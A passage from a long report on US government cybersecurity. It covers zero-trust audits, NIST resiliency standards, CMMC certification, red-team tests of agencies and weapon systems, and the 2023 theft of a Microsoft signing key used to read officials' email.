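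Twenty agencies had a fully developed zero trust plan, and NASA had part of one. The Department of Health and Human Services had no central plan. It told GAO that it was a large federation of agencies and was instead tracking each one's progress against a CISA scale. A more practical requirement was to record how far zero trust had progressed on every high-value and high-impact system. Thirteen agencies had finished this work, six had done part of it and three had done none.

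GAO made 40 recommendations to the other 17 agencies. Thirteen agreed with theirs, and four took no position. Officials blamed short staffing and limited funds, among other things.

The headline on Bracken's article overstates the audit's findings. GAO compared agencies' plans and records with federal guidance, but did not measure how far an intruder would get in any of the 22 agencies. The five successful agencies may not put every request through the checks that Google describes, and an agency with a poor plan may still have some good systems.

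Another audit suggests that the device checks have gaps. GAO's *Internet of Things* (2026) found that only seven of 22 civilian agencies had met all of OMB's requirements for an inventory of networked equipment, such as building controls and laboratory instruments. Seven others still had no inventory, though the first were due in September 2024. Agencies may have better records of their laptops, but an intruder can also work from an air-conditioning controller.

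### Has zero trust become another checklist?

There is a good deal of evidence that it has. The Defense Department, which has its own deadline in 2027, divided its target level of zero trust into 91 activities. It had completed 14% of them by the end of 2024, according to KPMG's *Move to NIST Rev. 5 now for a more secure government organization* (2025). Like the count of encrypted systems, that percentage gives a minor activity as much weight as one that would stop an intruder. GAO's *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) found that four of the department's 24 business IT programmes had no plan for meeting the deadline. When GAO reviewed the Secret Service's zero-trust plan, one of its two recommendations was to move public-facing systems to a newer form of internet address, which would do little to stop a spy. That recommendation was still open in January 2026.

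Officials at a conference covered in GovCIO's *Federal Agencies Push AI‑Enabled Zero Trust to Outpace Adversaries* described zero trust as part of a move away from compliance-driven security. Agencies' annual audits mostly don't cover which adversaries could target an agency, but GAO's Jennifer Franks told the conference that agencies should anticipate this.

A checklist can still contain better items. Phishing-resistant sign-in and limits on what each account can reach make an intruder's work harder, whether an agency adopts them out of conviction or to satisfy OMB. The consulting firm Guidehouse says many agencies made their earliest visible gains in identity, the area where OPM was weakest. A central government also needs a way to tell which agencies are behind.

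This reply is right about the controls but doesn't address the complaint about measurement. Microsoft tests its assumption of breach by sending in a red team, while GAO's reviewers mainly check whether an agency has documented its progress. An agency could get a more useful measurement by giving testers an ordinary employee's laptop and account and seeing what they can reach and how long it takes anyone to notice.

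### One key to every door

Some critics also worry that zero trust concentrates risk. If every application relies on the same sign-in system and policy engine, an intruder who controls them can enter any application. This is a practical concern because the SolarWinds intruders forged tokens that cloud services accepted as valid. Tishbi and colleagues acknowledge that every request at Google passes through the same core infrastructure, and that unreliable data can lead to wrong decisions about access.

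But the victims in 2020 already depended on a central sign-in system, and most had not adopted zero trust. Going back to a separate password for each application would give intruders more passwords to steal and defenders more places to watch. A central system is also easier to protect. The organisation can keep the signing key in hardware that will not release it, let very few people administer the system, and raise an alarm whenever a cloud service receives a token that the sign-in server has no record of issuing.

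Zero trust can also add a check that a forged token does not pass. If the gateway requires proof that the request comes from a registered device, the intruder must also tamper with the device records or take over a registered device. Suppose an intruder has a 10% chance of defeating each check. If the checks are independent, the chance of defeating both is 1%. If one administrator's account can change both, the chance rises to 10%.

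The objection is strongest against organisations that buy a single product, let the same few accounts run all of it and call the result zero trust. Microsoft's assume-breach policy covers identities as well as networks, yet in 2023 intruders stole one of the company's signing keys and used it to read government email. An organisation that takes the policy seriously has to plan for its sign-in system accepting intruders as legitimate users. Part of that is keeping essential work going during an attack, which is the subject of NIST's resiliency standards.

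## NIST's cyber resiliency standards

Two NIST publications address persistent, well-funded intruders, which NIST's baselines do not. SP 800-160 Volume 2 is a guide for engineers on keeping a system's essential functions running while an intruder is inside it. SP 800-172 lists extra security requirements that federal agencies can write into contracts. SP 800-160 Volume 2 is voluntary, but the Defense Department has turned part of SP 800-172 into an assessment that some contractors must pass to win work.

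### Four goals and fourteen techniques

*Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (Ross, Pillitteri et al., 2021), the revised SP 800-160 Volume 2, defines cyber resiliency as the ability to anticipate, withstand, recover from and adapt to attacks and other adverse conditions. It assumes that attackers will get into the system and stay for a long time.

An organisation anticipates attacks by making plans based on what it knows about its adversaries. It withstands an attack if its essential work continues, whether or not anyone has noticed the intruder. A payroll office, for example, still pays people on time even if it can't answer their questions. The organisation recovers by restoring the rest of its work, but it is hard to decide how far to trust the restored machines, because an intruder may use the confusion to get back in. It adapts by changing the system or the way people work as threats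 change.

These goals are supported by eight objectives, which engineers restate for each system. The objectives are to prevent attacks where possible, prepare responses, continue essential functions, constrain damage, reconstitute what was lost, understand dependencies, transform working procedures, and re-architect the system. Fourteen techniques serve these objectives.

| Technique | In a phrase |
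|---|---|
| Adaptive response | Change the defences as an attack unfolds |
| Analytic monitoring | Watch many kinds of activity and analyse them together |
| Contextual awareness | Keep a current picture of threats and of which work depends on which machines |
| Coordinated protection | Make separate defences work together |
| Deception | Mislead intruders or hide valuable things from them |
| Diversity | Use different products, so that one flaw does not affect everything |
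| Dynamic positioning | Spread functions and data out, and move them around |
| Non-persistence | Keep programs, data and connections only as long as needed |
| Privilege restriction | Limit what each user and program may do |
| Realignment | Remove functions and connections that the essential work does not need |
| Redundancy | Keep protected spares of critical things |
| Segmentation | Separate parts of a system by importance and trustworthiness |
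| Substantiated integrity | Check whether critical parts have been corrupted |
| Unpredictability | Make changes at random times or in random ways |

Several of these techniques are familiar from ordinary baselines. Twelve also help against fires, floods and failures. The other two, deception and unpredictability, work only against people because, as Ross and colleagues point out, there is no reason to try to mislead a natural hazard.

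No system can use every cyber resiliency technique at once, because the techniques interfere with one another. For example, functions that keep moving are hard for an intruder to find but also hard for defenders to monitor. Engineers therefore have to work out which functions are essential, study the system from an attacker's point of view, and compare possible changes.

Keeping essential work going is a good defense against sabotage and ransomware but a weaker one against espionage. OPM kept working throughout the theft of its background files, and no recovery plan could make those files secret again. The same is true of an AI model's weights once a spy has copied them. The most useful techniques against theft keep intruders away from the data or detect them before they can take it.

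### Protecting a build server

A software company's build server turns source code into the finished program that customers install. The SolarWinds intruders added their back door at about this stage. Ross and colleagues list tampering with build tools among the ways an adversary can stay hidden for a long time, because it puts malicious code into the product without changing the source code.

Suppose an intelligence service has taken over a programmer's laptop at such a company and wants to put a back door in the next release. The company has protected its build server with five of the techniques.

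The intruder first explores the office network and finds a machine that seems to be the build server, with a file that seems to hold the signing key. Both are decoys. No employee has any reason to touch them, so a connection to the machine is a strong sign of an intruder. This deception works while the intruder is still exploring. It is fairly cheap, but somebody has to respond to the alarm, and the company must isolate the decoy machine so that the intruder can't use it to attack other systems.

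The real server is on its own network segment. It can fetch source code from one internal store, but it can't reach the internet, and office computers can't connect to it. This makes it harder for the intruder to move from the laptop to the server and then contact an outside machine. The drawback is mostly inconvenience, because programmers can't sign in to fix a failed build and somebody has to check every outside component and copy it in. Segmentation can also limit what the company's own monitoring tools detect.

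If the intruder gets onto the server anyway, non-persistence limits how long a back door there survives. Every night the company erases the server and rebuilds it from a stored copy that it knows to be clean. Suppose the intruder needs to be there for 60 days, to study the build process and wait for a release, and each entry has a 5% chance of being noticed. If the company never rebuilds the server, the intruder enters once and has a 95% chance of going unnoticed. With weekly rebuilds the intruder must enter nine times, and with daily rebuilds 60 times:

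0.95⁹ ≈ 63%

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 5%

The real benefit is probably smaller, because an intruder who has got in undetected once can often get in the same way again. Rebuilding also takes time, and it destroys evidence unless the server first sends its logs elsewhere. The stored copy becomes a very attractive target, because each morning's rebuild would reinstall any back door planted in it.

Integrity checks come next, with a separate machine comparing the compiler and other tools with a list of digital fingerprints before each build. The company needs cryptographic fingerprints, which are practically impossible to forge, because an attacker can alter a file and still match the simple checksums that engineers use to detect damage. It also has to sign the list with a key that is not on the server. These checks can expose tampering before a release, but somebody must update the list whenever a tool changes,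 and may approve a corrupted tool by mistake.

Finally, the company builds every release a second time, on a server with a different operating system and different administrators, and compares the results. The intruder now has to make the same change on both servers without being caught. This diversity protects the product at the last stage, when the intruder alters it, but it is probably the most expensive of the five measures. Two builds of the same code often differ in harmless details, such as the time of the build, and engineers have to remove those differences before the comparison is useful. The second server is also another system to patch and monitor, and another target for attackers. The comparison will miss a back door if both servers use the same corrupted compiler, because it will add the same back door to both builds.

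None of the five measures helps if the intruder uses the programmer's account to put the back door into the source code, because both servers would then build software that contains it. To prevent that, the company could require a second programmer to approve every change.

### What the ATT&CK mapping can show

Ross and colleagues looked for resiliency measures that might counter each entry in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. Their tables list the measures, the matching controls in NIST's catalogue and the possible effects on the intruder. The fifteen effects fall into five groups: redirect, preclude, impede, limit and expose. For example, if an intruder scans a network from outside, a decoy might divert the scan and traffic analysis might detect it.

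Engineers can use the tables to find gaps in a plan. A company may discover that nearly everything it intends to buy detects or contains intruders, and that nothing would mislead them or prevent an attack from working.

But the tables show only that an effect is possible. A convincing decoy gets the same entry as one that an experienced intelligence officer would recognise in a minute. Ross and colleagues write that their analysis "does not and cannot assess how strongly" an intruder will feel any effect. Many of the countermeasures in the tables are "candidates" that the engineers worked out by reasoning, whereas ATT&CK's own come from observed incidents. The tables also do not cover insiders, because this part of ATT&CK does not, and recruiting an insider is one of the things a state can do best.

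### SP 800-172 and its three aims

Contractors hold a great deal of controlled unclassified information, such as some technical drawings of weapons. This information is not secret, but a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires them to protect it. NIST's basic list of requirements for doing so is SP 800-171. In the first edition of SP 800-172, NIST (2021) explained that the basic list was not designed to fully address high-end threats. SP 800-172 adds requirements for information connected with a critical programme or a high-value asset, which high-end attackers are likely to target.

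The last public draft of the current revision, Ross and Pillitteri's *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (2025), sets out three aims:

- Penetration-resistant architecture gives an adversary fewer chances to get into a system and stay there.
- Damage-limiting operations help an organisation detect successful break-ins and limit their effects, including the effects of those it never detects.
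- Cyber resiliency has the same meaning as in SP 800-160 Volume 2.

Each requirement is listed with the aims it serves and the effects it might have on an adversary. The requirement to use decoys, for example, serves damage limitation and resiliency, and is expected to detect attacks and reduce the harm. Ross and Pillitteri advise agencies to choose a balanced mix of requirements, because a defence built around one aim leaves the others weak. Another requirement is that two people authorise certain commands or actions. The software company needed this kind of rule for its source code. The agency specifies which commands or actions the rule covers. If it doesn't, the contractor has to decide, and may pick the ones that cause the least trouble.

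NIST released the final version, Revision 3, on 13 May 2026 under the same title as the draft. In *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* (2026), the law firm Wiley counted 80 requirements added, 12 withdrawn and 12 significantly changed. Much of the new material concerns purchasing and suppliers, which is sensible after SolarWinds. In the final version, Pillitteri and Ross (2026) say they do not expect agencies to select every requirement. The choice should depend on the agency's mission and on continuing risk assessments.

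### How the Pentagon turned it into a test

The Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) checks whether contractors have the required protections. In 2019, the department's auditors found that contractors who vouched for their own compliance often lacked them. The rules, in eCFR's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), set three levels.

| Level | Requirements | Who assesses the contractor |
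|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 basic ones | The contractor itself |
| 2 | 110, from SP 800-171 | The contractor or a certified outside firm, depending on the contract |
| 3 | 24 more, from SP 800-172 | The Defense Department's own assessors |

A contractor needs a perfect Level 2 result from an outside firm before it can seek Level 3, according to the National Law Review. One of Level 3's 24 requirements is that only equipment the organisation owns or has issued can use its systems.

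The programme began in November 2025 and has four phases that start a year apart. The department may ask for Level 3 in the second phase and intends to ask for it in all applicable contracts from the third.

Ross and colleagues said their resiliency guide was not a recipe. Their list of controls that support resiliency generally left out those that check compliance, such as whether all patches are up to date. They explained that resiliency focuses mainly on "evolving and adapting rather than on compliance". SP 800-172 grew out of the same thinking, but eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology* describes the score as a measure of which requirements a contractor has implemented.

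The department lost a good deal in the conversion. A submarine parts maker and a satellite software developer must meet the same 24 requirements, though an intelligence service might attack them quite differently. Assessors judge the requirements one by one, so they may not notice when one measure undermines another, as segmentation can when it stops monitoring tools from seeing parts of the network. The list is also hard to change. Lockheed's intruder changed tools in under three weeks, but Level 3 still uses the February 2021 edition, which NIST has replaced, and the department must write a new rule before it can adopt any of the 80 new requirements.

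The department also gained a way to make people do the work, which SP 800-160 Volume 2 could never provide. An engineer who wants a second build server has to compete with every other request for money, usually with only an argument about what a spy might do. The prospect of losing a contract is much more persuasive. Government assessors check the result, and a senior official at the company must affirm that it continues to comply. The department has also filled in blanks in the requirements itself, so contractors can't choose the easiest values for those.

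The exchange seems worthwhile for contractors who would otherwise do little, provided that nobody takes a Level 3 certificate as proof that a company can keep out an intelligence service. The department could also recover some of what it lost by requiring red-team exercises, whose results nobody knows in advance. Ross and colleagues count these exercises among the controls that support resiliency, and an assessor can check whether one took place, what the attackers reached and whether the company fixed the faults.

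### How good is the evidence?

The case for both standards rests mostly on engineering judgement, including the ATT&CK tables. Some of the techniques also come from fields with a long record. Computers on the Space Shuttle, for example, voted on certain manoeuvres so that one faulty machine could not decide alone. That supports redundancy against accidents, which seldom affect several machines in the same way at once. But an intruder who finds a flaw in one machine can use it on every identical one. This is a good argument for diversity, though it does not show how much diversity helps in practice.

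Ross and Pillitteri say they based new requirements partly on threat intelligence and data from attacks. That information describes what adversaries do, but it doesn't show whether contractors who met the requirements lost less than those who didn't.

None of this is evidence from real-world use. A useful field study would compare break-ins at Level 3 contractors with break-ins at similar companies that had reached only Level 2, measuring how long the intruders stayed and recording what they took. CMMC can't yet provide the data, because its rules provide for Level 3 in contracts only from the second phase, a year after the programme began. The comparison will still be difficult later, because the companies that need Level 3 are the ones spies most want to break into.

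The closest thing to field evidence comes from the SolarWinds victims whose firewalls stopped the intruders from going further. This is encouraging for segmentation, but it is one campaign, and those victims may have been better defended in other ways.

Ross and colleagues expect engineers to test their designs against simulated adversaries, both during development and when the system goes into production. An agency could learn a lot from a modest version of this, using two copies of the build server, one with the five measures and one without. It could give each copy its own red team, allow each team a month to put a harmless back door into a release, and compare how far the teams got and when anyone noticed.

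## Red-team tests of US agencies and weapon systems

US government red teams have attacked many systems, including weapons under development and a civilian agency's network. They usually got in, even though the people responsible for these systems often thought them secure because the required controls were in place.

### Two quarters to continue

GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) draws on reports of tests that Defense Department teams ran on selected weapons between 2012 and 2017. Most tests lasted a few days to a few weeks. Nearly every major programme that went through operational testing in those years had flaws that could stop the weapon from doing its job.

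In one test, two people got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A test official told GAO that such times mean little, because an adversary with years to spend doesn't care whether a password takes hours or days to guess. State intruders are that patient, but a slower entry gives defenders more chances to notice.

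The defenders seldom noticed the test teams. One team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went undetected even though it deliberately made its activity easy to spot. Often the equipment had recorded the attack, but nobody acted on the record. One system's intrusion alarm correctly detected the testers, but it was always red, so operators had learned to ignore it. When a team shut down another system by rebooting it, the operators didn't suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal. Another team displayed a pop-up message on users' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue.

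One programme had fixed only one of 20 flaws found in an earlier test, and the new test team used the same flaws to take control. Officials said they had worked out a solution but had not put it in place because of a contractor's error.

### A list of controls as proof

Officials at one defence agency told GAO they were confident in their systems' security, but they had only a list of installed controls to support this, and no test results. One of the test reports shows why such a list is weak evidence. The weapon system tested limited each user to the functions of their role, and an auditor could have marked that control as installed. But the system's internal messages were not encrypted, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's password and sign in as the administrator.

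These results are weaker evidence against compliance-based security than they appear, because the department had not applied its security policies to weapons at all until a few years before GAO's review. Before about 2014, programme offices tried to avoid security tests by arguing that they had no security requirements to meet. Any decent baseline also forbids default passwords and unread logs. The tests therefore mainly show that the baseline was missing and that officials could not tell this from their documents.

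Weapons are also harder to maintain than office computers. One programme was supposed to install patches within 21 days, but testing a patch fully could take months, since a faulty one might disable an aircraft in flight.

### Five months inside a civilian agency

In early 2023, CISA attacked an unnamed federal civilian agency without warning its defenders, in an exercise called SILENTSHIELD. The red team imitated a state intruder over a long period to measure dwell time (how long an intruder can stay in a network before anyone notices) more than speed of entry.

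The team first got in through a known, unpatched flaw in one of the agency's web servers. It took over that part of the network but could not cross into the Windows part because it had no working credentials for it. Separately, it got into the Windows network with a phishing email. It then found unsecured administrator credentials, took control of the whole Windows network and moved into a partner organisation.

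CISA promptly told a few trusted officials at the agency about the unpatched server. The agency still took more than two weeks to patch it and did not search it thoroughly for signs of an intruder. CISA's 2026 directive requires such a search for the most urgent flaws.

ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program* reports that the team went unnoticed for five months and that the agency learned of the break-in only because CISA revealed it. A real intruder would not have told the agency and could have stayed longer, perhaps as long as the one at OPM.

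SecurityWeek's *CISA Red Team Exercise Finds Critical Vulnerabilities in Federal Civilian Agency* lists weak separation between parts of the network and poor log collection among the agency's failings. The defenders also relied on detecting known malicious tools and addresses, as EINSTEIN did before the SolarWinds breach, so they missed the red team, which used different ones. CISA recommended watching for unusual behaviour instead, and allowing only expected connections.

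Livesay (2024) reports in *CISA details security flaws exposed at civilian agency through 'red team' testing* that the exercise ran for about eight months in all. That presumably left about three months for the second phase, in which the red team worked directly with the agency's staff on the weaknesses it had found. This design is sensible because the people who missed the attack could review their logs with the people who had carried it out.

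SILENTSHIELD covered one agency, so it can't show how common such failures are, but it does show what each model would have contributed. Prompt patching, an ordinary baseline requirement, would have kept the team out of the web server but not the Windows network, which the team entered by email. To stop the team there, the agency needed to secure its administrators' credentials and notice when someone used them in unusual ways.

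### Harder to get in, but how much harder?

The Pentagon's test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), oversees the testing of weapons under realistic conditions. It also pays for red teams to attack military networks during exercises so that commanders can practise keeping a mission going. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) covers 72 such assessments in the year to September 2025. In 16 of them, assessors examined how simulated attacks affected an exercise. In nine, testers tried to enter secure buildings and reach the computers inside. In six, red teams ran long campaigns in which they kept their access to networks and used it against several commands. Many of the rest examined new tools, including some for attacking adversaries.

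DOT&E found that red teams were having more trouble getting into networks and staying there. It gives detailed results to the networks' owners in classified form and doesn't publish how long the teams took to get in or to be detected, so outsiders can't tell how much harder it has become. DOT&E also wrote that the red teams need more resources, and teams that had fallen behind would find their work harder even if the defences had not changed.

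DOT&E reported the same trend for fiscal 2018. It added that the defences were not improving faster than potential adversaries' abilities (Edwards, 2019, *DoD's Operational Test & Evaluation Report Assesses Pentagon's Cybersecurity Posture*).

Defenders' failures in 2025 were often in how they responded to an alarm. Assessors found faults in how ships reported and classified incidents, how the services shared intelligence about attackers, and how commanders sent out specialist teams. At several sites, testers of physical security found weaknesses that would have let an intruder reach the networks.

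At cooperative events, red teams pointed out flaws and the systems' owners fixed them almost immediately. Six assessments of the Joint Fires Network, a priority system for the US command in the Pacific, helped its developers remove problems early. Navy ships also reported more of the simulated attacks, which DOT&E credits to defenders who sailed with the crews and handed out planned responses before each assessment. This preparation was good training, but it makes the result a poor guide to how a crew would react without warning.

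### Replacing the inspections

The Defense Department has tried to make its own security checks focus less on compliance. The headquarters that defends its networks used to run readiness inspections that scored whether required settings were in place. In March 2024 it replaced them with Cyber Operational Readiness Assessments, which focus on the weaknesses that matter most for defending against the techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, starting with machines that outsiders can reach. Assessors still mostly check for required conditions, but they now prioritize those conditions based on what is known about real intruders.

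A larger change followed on 24 September 2025, when the department, renamed the Department of War by the Trump administration, announced its Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. MeriTalk's *DoD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* reports that officials had spent months promising to "blow up" the existing Risk Management Framework, the department's version of NIST's steps. In its announcement, the department called the old framework "overly reliant on static checklists and manual processes".

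The construct has five phases. Engineers design security into a system, build it to that design, and stress-test it before it becomes fully operational. Automatic monitoring begins when the system goes into service, and dashboards then alert staff to threats as they appear. Ten principles apply throughout, including automation, tracking the controls that matter most, reusing one system's assessment for another, and "threat-informed testing to validate security".

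Much of this is compliance done faster, like the State Department's iPost. Systems still need an authorization to operate, for example, though continuous monitoring is supposed to keep it up to date. Price (2025), in *Understanding the DoD's New Cyber Security Risk Management Construct (CSRMC)*, argues that the key to making the construct work was already in NIST's guidance, which tells organisations to manage risk for the whole organisation, each mission and each system. The principle about testing would change more than the others, because a red team can break into a system that a dashboard shows as secure.

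The department had not completed the change by the spring of 2026. In February the contractor SealingTech's *What's next for the DoW's New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct?* (2026) described systems as still moving to the construct. DOT&E's report in March referred to the Risk Management Framework as a current process, as did guidance issued in May by DTE&A, the office responsible for tests during development. The guidance directed programmes to use their test results in the framework's control assessments. The Department of War's manual *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), which took effect on 25 February, sets procedures for those tests. Flaws found during development are cheaper to fix because the department has not yet built the weapon.

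### Fewer testers

The department cut DOT&E, the office that oversees testing, while it was promising more testing. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to drop any work that the law did not require. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows its authorised civilian posts falling from 89 that month to 30 in June, then recovering to 45 by January 2026. The cyber assessment programme fell from ten posts to five and then recovered to nine, so it lost a smaller share of its posts than the rest of the office.

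DOT&E also reduced the number of programmes it oversees from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. The armed services have their own test agencies, so they may still red-team a programme that DOT&E no longer oversees, but no independent office will review the plan. GAO concluded that the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight". Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that some remaining staff now cover more programmes, or kinds of warfare in which they have no expertise.

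CISA's red teams also shrank in early 2025, when the government ended contracts for two of them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Administration Shakes Up CISA with Staff and Funding Cuts* quotes a former contractor who said the first cut removed an entire red team and its support staff, over 100 people, and the second came the following week. CISA replied that it had not "laid off" its red team and had only ended contracts, to avoid duplicated work.

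Both accounts can be true, because ending a contract removes testers without laying off government employees. Neither establishes how many exercises like SILENTSHIELD the agency can still run. A year later, Broadband Breakfast's *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* reported that the agency was still short of staff. Agencies without their own red team have few other options for this kind of testing.

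### What thirty failed attacks would prove

A successful red-team attack proves that the system can be breached, even if the testers were lucky. The system's owner can usually tell from the testers' notes what to repair.

A failed attack proves much less than a successful one, because the testers may have been unskilled, short of time or looking in the wrong place. Many failed attacks together do provide some evidence of security, and statisticians have a simple way to calculate how much.

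Suppose each attempt has the same chance *p* of success, and the attempts are independent. The chance that *n* of them all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest success rate that is still plausible after *n* failures, set this equal to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

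This is called the rule of three. If 30 attempts all fail, the owner can be 95% confident that the success rate is no more than about 10%. That rate is still high if an intruder keeps trying. The table gives the exact limits and the chance that an intruder as good as the testers would get in at least once in 20 attempts if the true rate were at the limit.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of at least one success in 20 more attempts at that rate |
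|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Nearly 100% |
| 10 | 26% | Over 99% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 86% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 45% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 18% |

Few organisations will run 30 comparable tests. One team would need 20 years to repeat an eight-month exercise like SILENTSHIELD 30 times, and the network would change too much in that time for the attempts to be comparable. The attempts would hardly be independent either if the same people used the same methods each time. Even a perfect series would apply only to attackers like the testers. Three hundred failures by a team that sends deceptive emails would not be evidence of how well the network would withstand an intelligence service that recruits an administrator.

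### Penetrate and patch

The most serious objection to relying on red teams dates from the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. A 1972 planning study for the Air Force, led by the consultant James Anderson, argued that repairing known faults would not make existing systems safe enough. Two Air Force officers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, then attacked Multics, a shared computer system designed with more care for security than most. In *Multics Security Evaluation* (1974), they reported breaking in through faults in its hardware, software and operating procedures.

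Critics came to call the usual response "penetrate and patch". Testers find a hole, the maker repairs it, and the next testers find another. A repair can also create new holes, and a system may pass a test only because the testers missed others. Anderson, Schell and their colleagues wanted designers to put all access decisions into a small core, later known as a security kernel. Every request would have to pass through it, nobody could tamper with it, and it would be small enough for experts to check completely.

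A red team can't certify a system as secure. The alternative is for experts to show that a kernel enforces its rules, but a spy with a valid account can still get in without breaking those rules. Most organisations also run millions of lines of software that they did not write and can't replace.

Two red teams working separately can also give a rough estimate of how many flaws remain. Suppose each team finds 20 flaws and only four are on both lists. The second team found a fifth of what the first team found, so it probably found about a fifth of all the flaws. That suggests a total of 100, of which the teams have found 36 and missed 64. The true total is probably higher because, as GAO noted, testers tend to look for the easiest way in, so two teams will find many of the same flaws.

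A red-team test can measure whether defenders detect an intruder as well as whether the intruder can get in. Patching the web server in SILENTSHIELD fixed one vulnerability, while training the defenders to notice unusual activity on an administrator's account would also help against intruders who used vulnerabilities the defenders don't know about.

### What testers may not do

Red teams work under restrictions that a foreign intelligence service ignores. In one weapon test, the team had only 41 hours with the system. Another team could not attack the manufacturer's corporate network, although the weapon depended on it. Most tests left out industrial control equipment, which runs machinery such as a ship's engines, and none covered counterfeit parts. The law also bars testers from blackmailing an employee or breaking into a supplier without permission.

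Safety also limits these tests. One weapon test had to stop because a simple scan had made the system unsafe. Commanders also worry that a simulated attack will ruin an expensive exercise, and DOT&E reports that they mostly allow effects with little impact. Regulators that require staged attacks on banks and nuclear plants and AI companies that hire red teams have similar worries.

Testers can make up for some of this by starting with things a real intruder would have to obtain, such as design documents, an employee's account or a place inside the building. Some weapon programmes complained to GAO that this made the tests unrealistic. Officials at the test organisations and the NSA disagreed, saying the extra help makes up for the far greater time and money that real adversaries have. The theft of system manuals from OPM supports the officials' view. Starting inside also reveals weaknesses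 that a remote attack would miss. One weapon in GAO's review kept out remote attackers but not insiders or visitors who could get near the equipment.

Longer tests also help, and DOT&E's six long campaigns are an improvement on a test limited to 41 hours. But no budget covers years of work against every important system, so someone has to choose the systems a foreign state would most want and test those thoroughly.

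Secrecy is the hardest limit to judge from outside. The department has good reason not to publish a list of working attacks on its weapons, but secrecy also hides a lack of progress. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, says in its archive of documents from the department's test office, DOT&E, that the office has removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports. GAO showed in 2018 that auditors can publish how long testers took to break in, and how long they took to be detected, without naming the weapon. If DOT&E did the same every year, and stated how many people each red team had and for how long, Congress could judge whether the teams are struggling because defences have improved or because the teams are too small.

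## The 2023 theft of government email from Microsoft's certified cloud

An agency that rents its email from a cloud company usually can't send a red team against the company's servers, so it must rely on someone else's assessment of them. US agencies use the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which OMB set up in December 2011. In May and June 2023, intruders linked to China read the email of senior US officials on a Microsoft service that had held a FedRAMP authorization for more than eight years.

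### One assessment for many agencies

Before FedRAMP, each agency vetted cloud services itself, and agencies sometimes interpreted the same requirements differently. The investigative news organisation ProPublica describes the process that replaced this. A cloud company hires and pays an outside firm, approved by FedRAMP, to assess its service against controls from NIST's catalogue. An agency that wants the service reviews the results, and one of its officials signs an authorization to operate. FedRAMP's staff then do a final review and list the service on a public website. Other agencies can rely on the same documents, though an official at each agency must still accept the risk.

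Reuse saves agencies much work, but it also means that if the first assessor overlooks a flaw, every later agency probably will too.

The affected government service was Microsoft's Government Community Cloud (GCC), which includes the email system Exchange Online. According to ExecutiveBiz's *Microsoft Obtains FedRAMP Authorization to Deploy Office 365 at HHS* (2014), Dynamic Research Corp. assessed it at the moderate level, and the inspector general's office at the Department of Health and Human Services granted its FedRAMP authorization. FedRAMP's current listing, *Microsoft 365 Government Community Cloud & Supporting Services*, gives the authorization date as 20 November 2014 and lists 97 authorizations.

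The authorization covered only Microsoft's US government plans, not the commercial, foreign and personal accounts that the intruders also entered. But Microsoft told customers that its Government Community Cloud (GCC) ran on the same shared service as commercial Office 365. It is unclear whether the assessors ever examined the separate system where the problem began, which issued signing keys for personal accounts.

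### A key from 2016

The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of federal officials and outside experts that studied major incidents. Microsoft calls the intruders Storm-0558. Google linked them to the group that broke into its network in 2009.

Microsoft had two sign-in systems, one for consumer accounts such as Hotmail and one for businesses and governments. Each signed its tokens with its own secret keys, and a token signed with a consumer key should have opened only consumer mailboxes.

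The business system replaced its keys automatically. In the consumer system, which was more than 20 years old, staff replaced keys infrequently and by hand. They stopped in 2021, after the manual process led to a major cloud outage. Microsoft had planned to retire one key, issued in 2016, in March 2021, but it remained valid, and Microsoft had no automatic alert for the key's age.

The second fault arose after Microsoft, at customers' request, built a single place where software could look up the current keys of both systems. Microsoft did not adequately update the code that checks tokens, so some applications, including email, could not tell the two kinds of key apart. If someone used a consumer key to sign a token for a diplomat's mailbox, Exchange Online would find the key on the combined list, confirm that the signature was genuine and open the mailbox.

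Storm-0558 had the 2016 key and discovered, perhaps by trial and error, that it worked on government accounts. The two faults together let the group open essentially any Exchange Online mailbox. Multi-factor sign-in did not protect the accounts, just as it had not stopped the tokens forged after the SolarWinds breach.

The intruders used this access sparingly, entering mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns, and Congressman Don Bacon. The intruders downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, shortly before Secretary of State Antony Blinken visited Beijing. The first known access was on 15 May 2023, but the intrusion may have started earlier, because Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days.

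### Forty-six hypotheses

Nobody has publicly established how Storm-0558 got the key. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses and assigned teams to test them. The hypotheses included an insider who stole the key as it was being created and a quantum computer that could break the encryption.

In September 2023 Microsoft published an apparent explanation of how Storm-0558 got the key, *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition*. According to Microsoft, part of the consumer signing system crashed in April 2021, and the key ended up in a file recording the contents of the system's memory. Staff moved the file to the corporate network for debugging, and Storm-0558 reached it through an engineer's account.

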